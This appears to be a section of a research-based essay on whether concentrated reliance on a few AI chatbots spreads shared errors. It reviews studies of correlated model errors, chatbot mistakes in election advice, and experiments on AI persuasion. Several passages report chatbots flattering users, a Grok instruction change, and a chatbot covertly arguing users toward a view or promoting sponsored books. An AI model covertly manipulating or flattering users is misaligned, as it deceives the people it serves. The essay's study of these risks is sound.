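Suppose 100 companies each serve 1 percent of the public, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of making a harmful change in any year. On average, such changes affect about 1 percent of the public a year. If a single company with the same 1 percent chance serves everyone, the average is the same, but in most years nobody is affected and about once a century everybody is. People who get a strange answer from one of 100 companies can also compare it with answers from the other 99, while people who all rely on one company need some other kind of source.

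A central operator also makes correction much faster. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old model for hundreds of millions of people, whereas schools had to replace every copy of the textbooks that gave the wrong number of chromosomes. However, restoring a model changes only its future answers. OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the update, but users who had acted on bad advice that weekend would have had to work out for themselves that the announcement applied to their conversations. When the problem is false articles, a company that blocks them protects only its own users.

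A company can reverse a change quickly only if somebody notices it, and outsiders played a large part in exposing both the flattery and the altered Grok. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that central AI systems for fighting misinformation can make people overconfident in fallible authorities, and argues for preserving open disagreement among the many people who pass information on. Outsiders can complain, but the company decides whether an answer counts as a mistake. xAI called the May change unauthorized and withdrew it. If its managers had approved the same instruction, users would have received the same replies, and xAI might have defended them as policy.

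## Do many people rely on a few systems that err alike?

The altered instructions at xAI affected only people who read Grok's replies. One fault can mislead far more people if many people reason through a few AI systems and these systems err alike. These two conditions are the first two premises of the concentration argument.

### How many people use how few systems

In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33 percent in 2024, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*. It summarizes *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a survey of 5,119 adults. Forty-four percent of adults had used ChatGPT, 24 percent Google's Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI and 6 percent Claude. If nearly all of these people still use chatbots,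 about nine in ten users have tried ChatGPT, and the average user has tried about two of the five. These figures count someone who tried Copilot once the same as someone who asks ChatGPT everything, so they don't show how many questions each company's chatbot answers.

People are also using AI more often. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent over the same period. Scientists rely on it more than most people do. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues report that nearly half of 637 scientists in the US and UK used AI every day.

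Other people read AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. Google uses its Gemini models for both these summaries and the Gemini chatbot, so checking one against the other provides little independent confirmation.

Reliance on AI for a particular subject can be much lower. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll from September 2026, 21 percent of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) adds that 12 percent would use it to find out how to vote. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only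 8 percent were using chatbots for the elections in mid-October. Two fifths of that group, or about 3 percent of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. But a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

These surveys asked different questions. Pew asked about current use of chatbots, AP-NORC also asked about planned use, and some people in the third survey who said they had searched with "AI tools" may have meant the summaries in a search engine. A fourth result, cited in WXYZ's *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research*, is close to Pew's. In that study, 20 percent of AI users had turned to AI for politics, which is about a tenth of all adults if half of adults use AI. By Pew's figures, even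 if every chatbot had made a false claim about the elections, fewer than one adult in ten would have received it directly, though those people could have repeated it to others.

### The case for variety

Even heavy use of AI need not give everyone the same errors. Several companies compete to build the best model, and they have reasons to build theirs differently. Many developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Even people who use the same model can get different answers, because they word their questions differently and chatbots choose their words partly at random. If this variety leads to different errors, a second chatbot is a useful check on the first, and a fault in a popular model will stand out because its rivals don't share it.

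That depends on whether the systems get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers. Companies that compete on accuracy have no particular reason to make their systems' errors differ from those of their competitors' systems.

### The same wrong answers

The largest direct test is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models on three datasets. The first came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, then rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

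Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at the questions that both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, and two models picking among them at random would agree one third of the time. The actual models agreed 60 percent of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, and there the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

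Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where the expected rate of agreement was about 13 points higher if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models had more similar errors on all three datasets, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and, where known, shared architecture.

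Better models can agree more often when both are wrong and still give the same wrong answer less often overall, because they are both wrong less often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 30 percent of questions and agree on half of those, which is 15 percent of all questions. If two strong models are both wrong on 10 percent and agree on three quarters of those, they give the same wrong answer to only 7.5 percent. Someone who consults the strong pair will encounter fewer shared errors, but when both models are wrong, their answers will differ only a quarter of the time rather than half, so comparing them is less likely to reveal the error.

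The chance rate of one third is also a low baseline. Test writers choose tempting wrong answers, so two people who both missed a question would probably agree more than a third of the time too, but Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare. Some of the models' agreement may even be on right answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions in the test Helm uses contain errors. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake, and this happens more often with accurate models.

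Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. Stronger models lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

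### Twenty employers, one ranking

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm uses a model to rank all the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms picked their interviewees at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and the other 75 percent would get none.

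However, 20 firms that judged applicants perfectly for the same job would also rank them identically and shut out the same 75 percent. Some of the excluded fifth were presumably unsuited to the job. The figure measures how much the models' rankings overlap, not the share of good applicants treated unfairly. Still, a good applicant whom one model underrates has fewer real second chances than there are other employers.

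In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose among their offers. Of the arrangements that used models, a single shared model was worst for the firms because it left more of the best-suited applicants without a job. But applicants who were hired were happiest with their jobs under this arrangement, since the same favored people received several offers and could take the best. Firms did best when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this drawback.

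### Forecasts and their shared outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models also make similar errors when they predict events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had since been settled. Spiro calculated each model's signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a forecast of 70 percent for an event that didn't happen has an error of 0.7.

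The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Some models might have seen the outcomes in their training data, but the average was 0.78 when Spiro left out the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to one oracle with some noise.

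The comparison with people doesn't work, because every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. If the event happens, everyone's error is zero or negative, and if it doesn't, everyone's is zero or positive. Errors therefore rise and fall together even among forecasters who have nothing in common. If two people's forecasts both have variance *V* and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, which have variance *W*, the correlation between their errors is

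*W*/(*W* + *V*)

Suppose half the events happen, so that *W* is 0.25, and the two people each write down random numbers between 0 and 1, so that *V* is 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, which is almost as high as for Spiro's models.

Skilled forecasters have the same problem. Two forecasters might each average 70 percent on events that happen and 30 percent on events that don't, with separate random scatter around those averages (a standard deviation of 20 points). Their errors would have a correlation of 0.69, even though the forecasters are independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires.

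Spiro took the human figure from earlier research, not from these questions. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, with errors calculated the same way. One could also calculate the models' correlations separately for events that happened and events that didn't, since the outcome is the same within each group and can't create a correlation. Until somebody does this, the 0.77 correlation can't show that the models are more alike than people are. It does correctly imply that averaging the three models' forecasts improves them very little, but the same would be true of the blind guessers.

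Spiro also found, independently of the correlation, that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, so they tended to err in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results don't have the same weakness as the forecasts, but their résumé ratings do, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

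### Committees of models

A newer experiment avoids the problem by holding the correct answer fixed. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item four times, producing 174,384 votes. Li and Hai measured the correlations separately for items the models should have approved and items they should have rejected.

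Li and Hai report the latent correlation between models' votes. This measure assumes that each vote comes from a hidden score, with the model approving whenever the score falls on one side of a cutoff, and it measures how closely two models' hidden scores move together. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so taking the majority of three answers barely reduced its errors.

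A latent correlation of 0.6 isn't comparable with Spiro's 0.77, and it is higher than the correlation between the votes. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their votes. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if they were independent. By the effective-number formula, a panel of such models, however large, is equivalent to at most about three independent ones. Under Li and Hai's statistical model, the majority vote of an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one alone.

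These shared errors also affected how real committees of models performed. Li and Hai estimated each model's accuracy and correlations on half the items, then predicted how various committees would do on the other half. Predictions that allowed for shared errors explained about 97 percent of the variation in the results, compared with 84 percent for predictions that assumed independence.

Among pairs of open-weight models from different families, the middle 90 percent of latent correlations ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each model is right 80 percent of the time, a large committee would remove nearly four fifths of a single model's errors at the low end of that range, but only a tenth at the high end. Knowing that two models came from different companies did little to predict whether they would complement each other. After allowing for the models' abilities and the type of task, Li and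 Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on the items they should have rejected.

### Questions without a right answer

Many requests to chatbots, such as for a slogan or an idea, have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists were, with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from different companies both used the words "sleek, without compromising" to describe a range of iPhone cases. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

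Any two answers to the same question resemble each other, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but noted that these figures only illustrated the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a fairer comparison by scoring pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remained, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

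Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of 750 new answers from 15 models compared time to a river. But people have made this comparison since ancient Greece, and nobody knows how often they would make it if asked the same question today. The researchers tried to find out by paying people online for answers, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. The trial was small, but it suggests that people already rely heavily on these systems.

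Different prompts brought back some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But they found no clear increase in the number of different ideas.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 Americans 12 simple tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and others had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

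| Task | Same model twice | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Even two different models gave the same answer more than twice as often as two people did when they had no reason to match. Models from rival companies are therefore more alike than people are, at least on small choices like these. But agreement between different models fell from 37 to 9 percent when the instructions called for different answers, so the objection about prompts is partly right, and instructions can reduce much of the sameness. The objection applies less to ordinary use, where few people ask a chatbot for an answer that nobody else is getting. Because no color is a wrong answer, neither this experiment nor *Artificial Hivemind* measures shared errors.

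### Why separately built models err alike

Companies train their models on much the same public text, so a gap or mistake in that text can affect all of them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze a simple case in which several models learn from one set of data that happens to include nobody from some small group. The models may be very accurate overall, yet all of them can fail on members of that group. If the group makes up a share *p* of the population and the data cover *N* people chosen at random, the chance that the data miss the group entirely is

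(1 − *p*)^*N*

If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37 percent chance of including no one from it. Lowering that chance to 1 percent takes a sample of about 4,600. Training more models on the original data doesn't help, because if the group is missing from that data, none of the models can learn about it. But some errors come from random choices made during training, and Cohen and colleagues show that training several models on the same data can make it much less likely that all of them fail for that reason.

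Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested ChatGPT with an invented voter whose views matched those of the opposition party Tisza. ChatGPT failed to recommend the party 90 percent of the time, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. The article mentions gaps in training data as one possible reason, and older text contains little about Tisza, which rose quickly after 2024.

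Similar training methods are another likely cause. Spiro suggests that training different models to give answers people like may teach them the same habits. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some models also learn from text that other models wrote, which would pass on mistakes directly. They stress that they can't tell whether this happens, because companies keep their training details secret.

Models' errors may also become more similar simply because the models become more accurate. Suppose a multiple-choice question about the year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War offers 1648, which is correct, along with 1649, 1789 and 1945. A model with no knowledge of history may choose any of the three wrong dates, but one with a fair amount will err only by choosing 1649. Two good models that both miss the question will therefore give the same answer, even if their developers shared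 no data or methods. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate such near misses from other errors.

Near misses would help explain why more accurate models had more similar errors. They are a less alarming cause than copying, because getting a treaty's date wrong by a year rarely hurts anyone, but a near miss about a dose or a deadline can matter a great deal. Competition between companies won't remove this kind of similarity, because it comes from accuracy itself.

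### What chatbots told voters

The best evidence that current systems differ comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven AI services. Accuracy depended more on which chatbot answered than on the question. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

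Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared results from that interface with results from the ordinary website and found them similar. Rankings may not carry over to other elections. Digital Trends describes a test during Scotland's 2026 election in which ChatGPT made errors in 46.2 percent of its answers, compared with 34.1 percent across all five services tested.

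Different error rates show that the choice of chatbot matters, but not that the chatbots err on different questions. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude had answered the same 100 questions, and ChatGPT got 10 wrong and Claude got 33 wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about three questions. But ChatGPT's 10 errors could all be among Claude's 33. In either case, ChatGPT would be right on at least 23 of the questions Claude got wrong, so a Claude user would gain a lot from checking with ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who checked with Claude might not catch any errors, and would see Claude contradict at least 23 correct answers.

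Measuring how much errors overlap requires comparing systems' answers to the same question, and the few public examples give mixed results. A BBC journalist published an invented story that he was the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Digital Trends reports that within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, but Claude was not. Shortly before the midterms, NewsGuard asked AI tools about a false accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. AFP reports that AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. Two of those three are Google products, so at most two companies shared the error. AFP later ran its own test, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and the AI tools cited the fact-checkers instead.

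The clearest case of chatbots sharing an error in voting advice comes from the Netherlands, where the data protection authority tested four of them before the 2025 parliamentary election. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, writes that they vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. According to Digital Trends, they steered voters to those two in 56 percent of conversations. A Dutch voter who doubted one chatbot's advice and asked another would often have been directed to the same two parties.

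## Do people take over the systems' errors?

The third premise of the concentration argument is that people take over the systems' errors. This isn't guaranteed, since a Dutch voter whom two chatbots steered toward the same party could still have voted for another one. Researchers have tested three different versions of the premise. Some tested whether people adopt a false answer, which is the premise as stated. Others measured whether people's opinions move toward a system's, which may bring them closer to the truth or further from it. A third group found that people who use AI have more similar ideas, but similar ideas aren't necessarily wrong.

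The evidence is clearest for false answers, because experimenters know the right ones. Shaw and Nave's participants did much worse on puzzles with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reported in 2024 that repeated exposure to a biased AI system can also change how people judge for themselves. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched on about 33 percent of trials, and working with it made them more biased. But they could not look up the right answer, and they had just heard that the system was trained for the task. People outside a laboratory usually have more information for deciding whether to trust an AI's answer.

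### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro, who compared three models' forecasts on the website Metaculus, also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to the site's human forecasters. Spiro used 179 yes-or-no questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the forecasters' combined prediction from just before November 1, 2022, and the first one recorded after February 1, 2023. If forecasters had begun to copy AI, their predictions should have moved toward the models' forecasts.

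They did move that way, though only slightly (a correlation of 0.20). But people and models could both have been heading toward the truth, the people because they read the news and the models because they had learned from text written later. Spiro separated the two explanations with the equation

shift in the crowd's forecast = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + *b*₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

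where the outcome is 1 or 0, as before. Here *b*₁ measures movement toward the truth, and *b*₂ measures any further pull toward the models. Spiro estimated *b*₁ at 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for *b*₂ was 0.023, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.36). Even taken at face value, it means that if the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved less than half a point toward it.

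By Spiro's calculation, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise the chance to 80 percent, but going by the published figures, it would take about 1,300. The 95 percent confidence interval for *b*₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd might have moved as much as 7 percent of the way to the models' forecasts, but probably not much further.

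The timing is a bigger limitation. The later predictions date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have been consulting it regularly, and the three models Spiro tested did not exist yet. The forecasters were also unusually skilled. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the models. (Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.) People who forecast that much better than a model have good reason to ignore it. Metaculus also combines forecasts by taking a weighted median, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely change the result. The study is therefore decent evidence that one expert crowd kept its independence in early 2023, but weak evidence about ordinary users in 2026.

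In another test, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and measured how much people and models overestimated the chances of events in each. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87). Both groups overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points. For questions that closed after the launch, the correlation was −0.28. If people had been absorbing the models' biases, the patterns should have become more similar. Spiro concludes that the models had learned existing human biases from the text they were trained on.

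That is plausible, but five subjects are too few to establish it. The drop from 0.87 to −0.28 could be chance, and the 0.87 itself is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.053). Leaving out technology, which had only 16 questions before the launch, lowers the 0.87 to about 0.55. The human and model errors are also calculated from the same outcomes, as in Spiro's comparison of the models with one another. If unusually few of the predicted inventions arrived on time, people and models would both seem too optimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other.

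If Spiro is right, though, looking for copied errors would miss the harm. Someone who already overestimates new technology and asks a model with the same bias won't change their mind, so a study that measures changes in belief would find no effect. The harm would be that they kept a belief that a skeptical colleague might have talked them out of.

### Open and hidden persuasion

AI systems can change people's minds when used to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rate it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a conversation about something neutral, ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points toward the persuader's side, professional canvassers 6.9, elite competitive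 debaters 8.3, and AI systems 13 or 14. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. These findings support the third premise more than the size of the shifts does, because they suggest that false claims spread as easily as true ones. However, the experiment did not randomize accuracy, so the comparison between true and false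 claims is only correlational.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, typically about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. Together, these results suggest that most of the shift wears off within a year unless something renews it.

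A chatbot that someone uses every day could keep renewing its influence on their opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

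Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a long argument about policy. Their result depends on how often people brought up the policy, which most users probably do rarely. It is therefore a good measure of what a slanted chatbot would do in ordinary use, which is what the premise is about, though it is a poor measure of how persuasive each hidden argument was. Still, if half of an electorate used a chatbot that moved its users one point in the same direction, the overall result would shift by half a point, and some elections are closer than that.

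Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology. The tools are persuasive enough, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Tadepalli's argument is weaker for hidden influence, which is designed to be hard to detect, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that there may not be much of it.

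Hidden persuasion seems to work better in shopping than in politics. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Promotion was nearly three times as effective when it came from the chatbot as when it appeared in the search results. A shopper has to choose on the spot and often knows nothing about the books, whereas most people asked about taxes already have some opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar fact is more like the shopper, so people are probably most likely to take over a system's errors on subjects they have never thought about.

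Being persuaded by an AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In one of its experiments, people explained their reasons for such a belief, then either discussed them with GPT-5.2 for three rounds or read a single message tailored to those reasons. An opinion shift therefore counts as evidence that people take over a system's errors only if we know the system was wrong.

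### Suggestions while writing

AI can also influence people by finishing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

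A larger study by much the same team got a similar result with more divisive topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants moved about half a point toward the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even when they didn't accept the suggested text (Particle, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Most were unaware of the bias. The suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

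Warning people beforehand didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did an explanation afterward. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because such warnings and explanations had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible reason why AI suggestions can change writers' views. Writers turn their attention to the suggestions, which influence which ideas feel natural to pursue next. When writers rework a suggestion in their own style and add their own experiences, its point of view becomes part of their argument. The study compares this with the way news coverage affects which issues people consider important. Its evidence does not establish cause and effect, but the explanation would account for changes in view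 among people who rejected the suggested words.

Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale's length, about the same proportional shift as the AI persuaders achieved in a 14-minute conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had only a tiny effect, but Velez and colleagues waited for people to raise the subject themselves. In the writing experiments, everyone had to write about the disputed subject, saw slanted suggestions as they typed, and answered the survey right afterward. A slanted writing assistant would therefore matter most where many people have to write about the same question, as when all of a country's students get the same essay topic.

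### Toys and stories

Creative tasks usually have no wrong answers. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a study in which Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch examined how much people's ideas overlapped. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle." Overlapping concepts appeared in 94 percent of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT, while those produced without it were all different.

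Meincke and colleagues reanalyzed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, in which each participant submitted one idea and outside judges rated it. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* notes that the judges found the ideas produced with ChatGPT more creative on average. The loss of diversity appears only when the ideas are compared with one another. Across five experiments, ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that one experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left little room for variety to begin with. It also reports that participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, so the model did not cause all of the similarity.

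Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found the same trade-off in 2024, when they had about 300 people write very short stories. Readers rated the stories by people who could get ideas from GPT-4 as more creative, but these stories were more alike than those by people working alone. Later research seems to support this finding. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, cites an analysis that pooled 379 experimental conditions and found that AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of the group's ideas by 0.86. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of 25 models suggests that using a different company's model would restore only part of the variety.

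### The range of topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues also studied narrowing, in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences published between 1980 and 2025 (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI. They then represented each paper as a list of 768 numbers, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured the "diameter" of the space that a batch of papers covered. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, which gave them a strong incentive to keep using it.

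Hao and colleagues' comparison shows that AI papers are more alike than other papers. It doesn't show that AI is shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which is how they describe the result. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and adding a few similar papers to a large and varied collection doesn't make the rest less varied. The range of science as a whole would shrink only if scientists dropped other topics to work with AI. This may be happening, since AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data, but the 4.63 percent figure doesn't measure it. Part of the similarity may also come from wording, because papers that use the same methods describe them in the same terms.

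Most of the AI in these papers was also very different from a chatbot. It included programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements. The researchers call their results for the period since ChatGPT preliminary. A biologist who uses a program to count cells isn't taking over its ideas, but it may still influence which questions the biologist asks, because it is useful only where there is a lot of data.

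Later research partly agrees. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined 227 million scholarly works in 46 fields and also found that research using AI was concentrated in a few topics. Journals retracted this research more often, except in some fields of physical science and engineering. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the existing evidence mixed, because AI can extend what each scientist can do while drawing many of them to the same areas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions research settings in which AI directed attention to less explored areas. It also describes a theoretical model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in well-understood fields, and only very capable AI leads them to attempt something new. If Gans is right, a study of mostly older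 tools may be a poor guide to the effect of current ones.

### When sameness harms reasoning

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) count the narrowing of ideas among the main ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. Whether narrowing does this damage depends on what the group is trying to do. If nine people ask a chatbot when the Second World War ended and all answer 1945, their agreement is harmless. But agreement can do a lot of harm when a group is still looking for the answer.

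Suppose nine investigators each name the most likely source of a food-poisoning outbreak. Working alone, each has a 20 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 40 percent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, and they accept its answer. Each investigator is twice as likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of them is right falls from about 87 to 40 percent.

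The longer list is better if the investigators can send food samples to a laboratory, because the tests will identify the right restaurant. If they have no time for tests and must close one restaurant tonight, they would do better to follow the chatbot than to pick one of their nine names at random. Sameness is therefore most harmful when a group can test several ideas, as in brainstorming and much of science. Scientists also need some overlap, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that it can help researchers replicate and extend one another's results.

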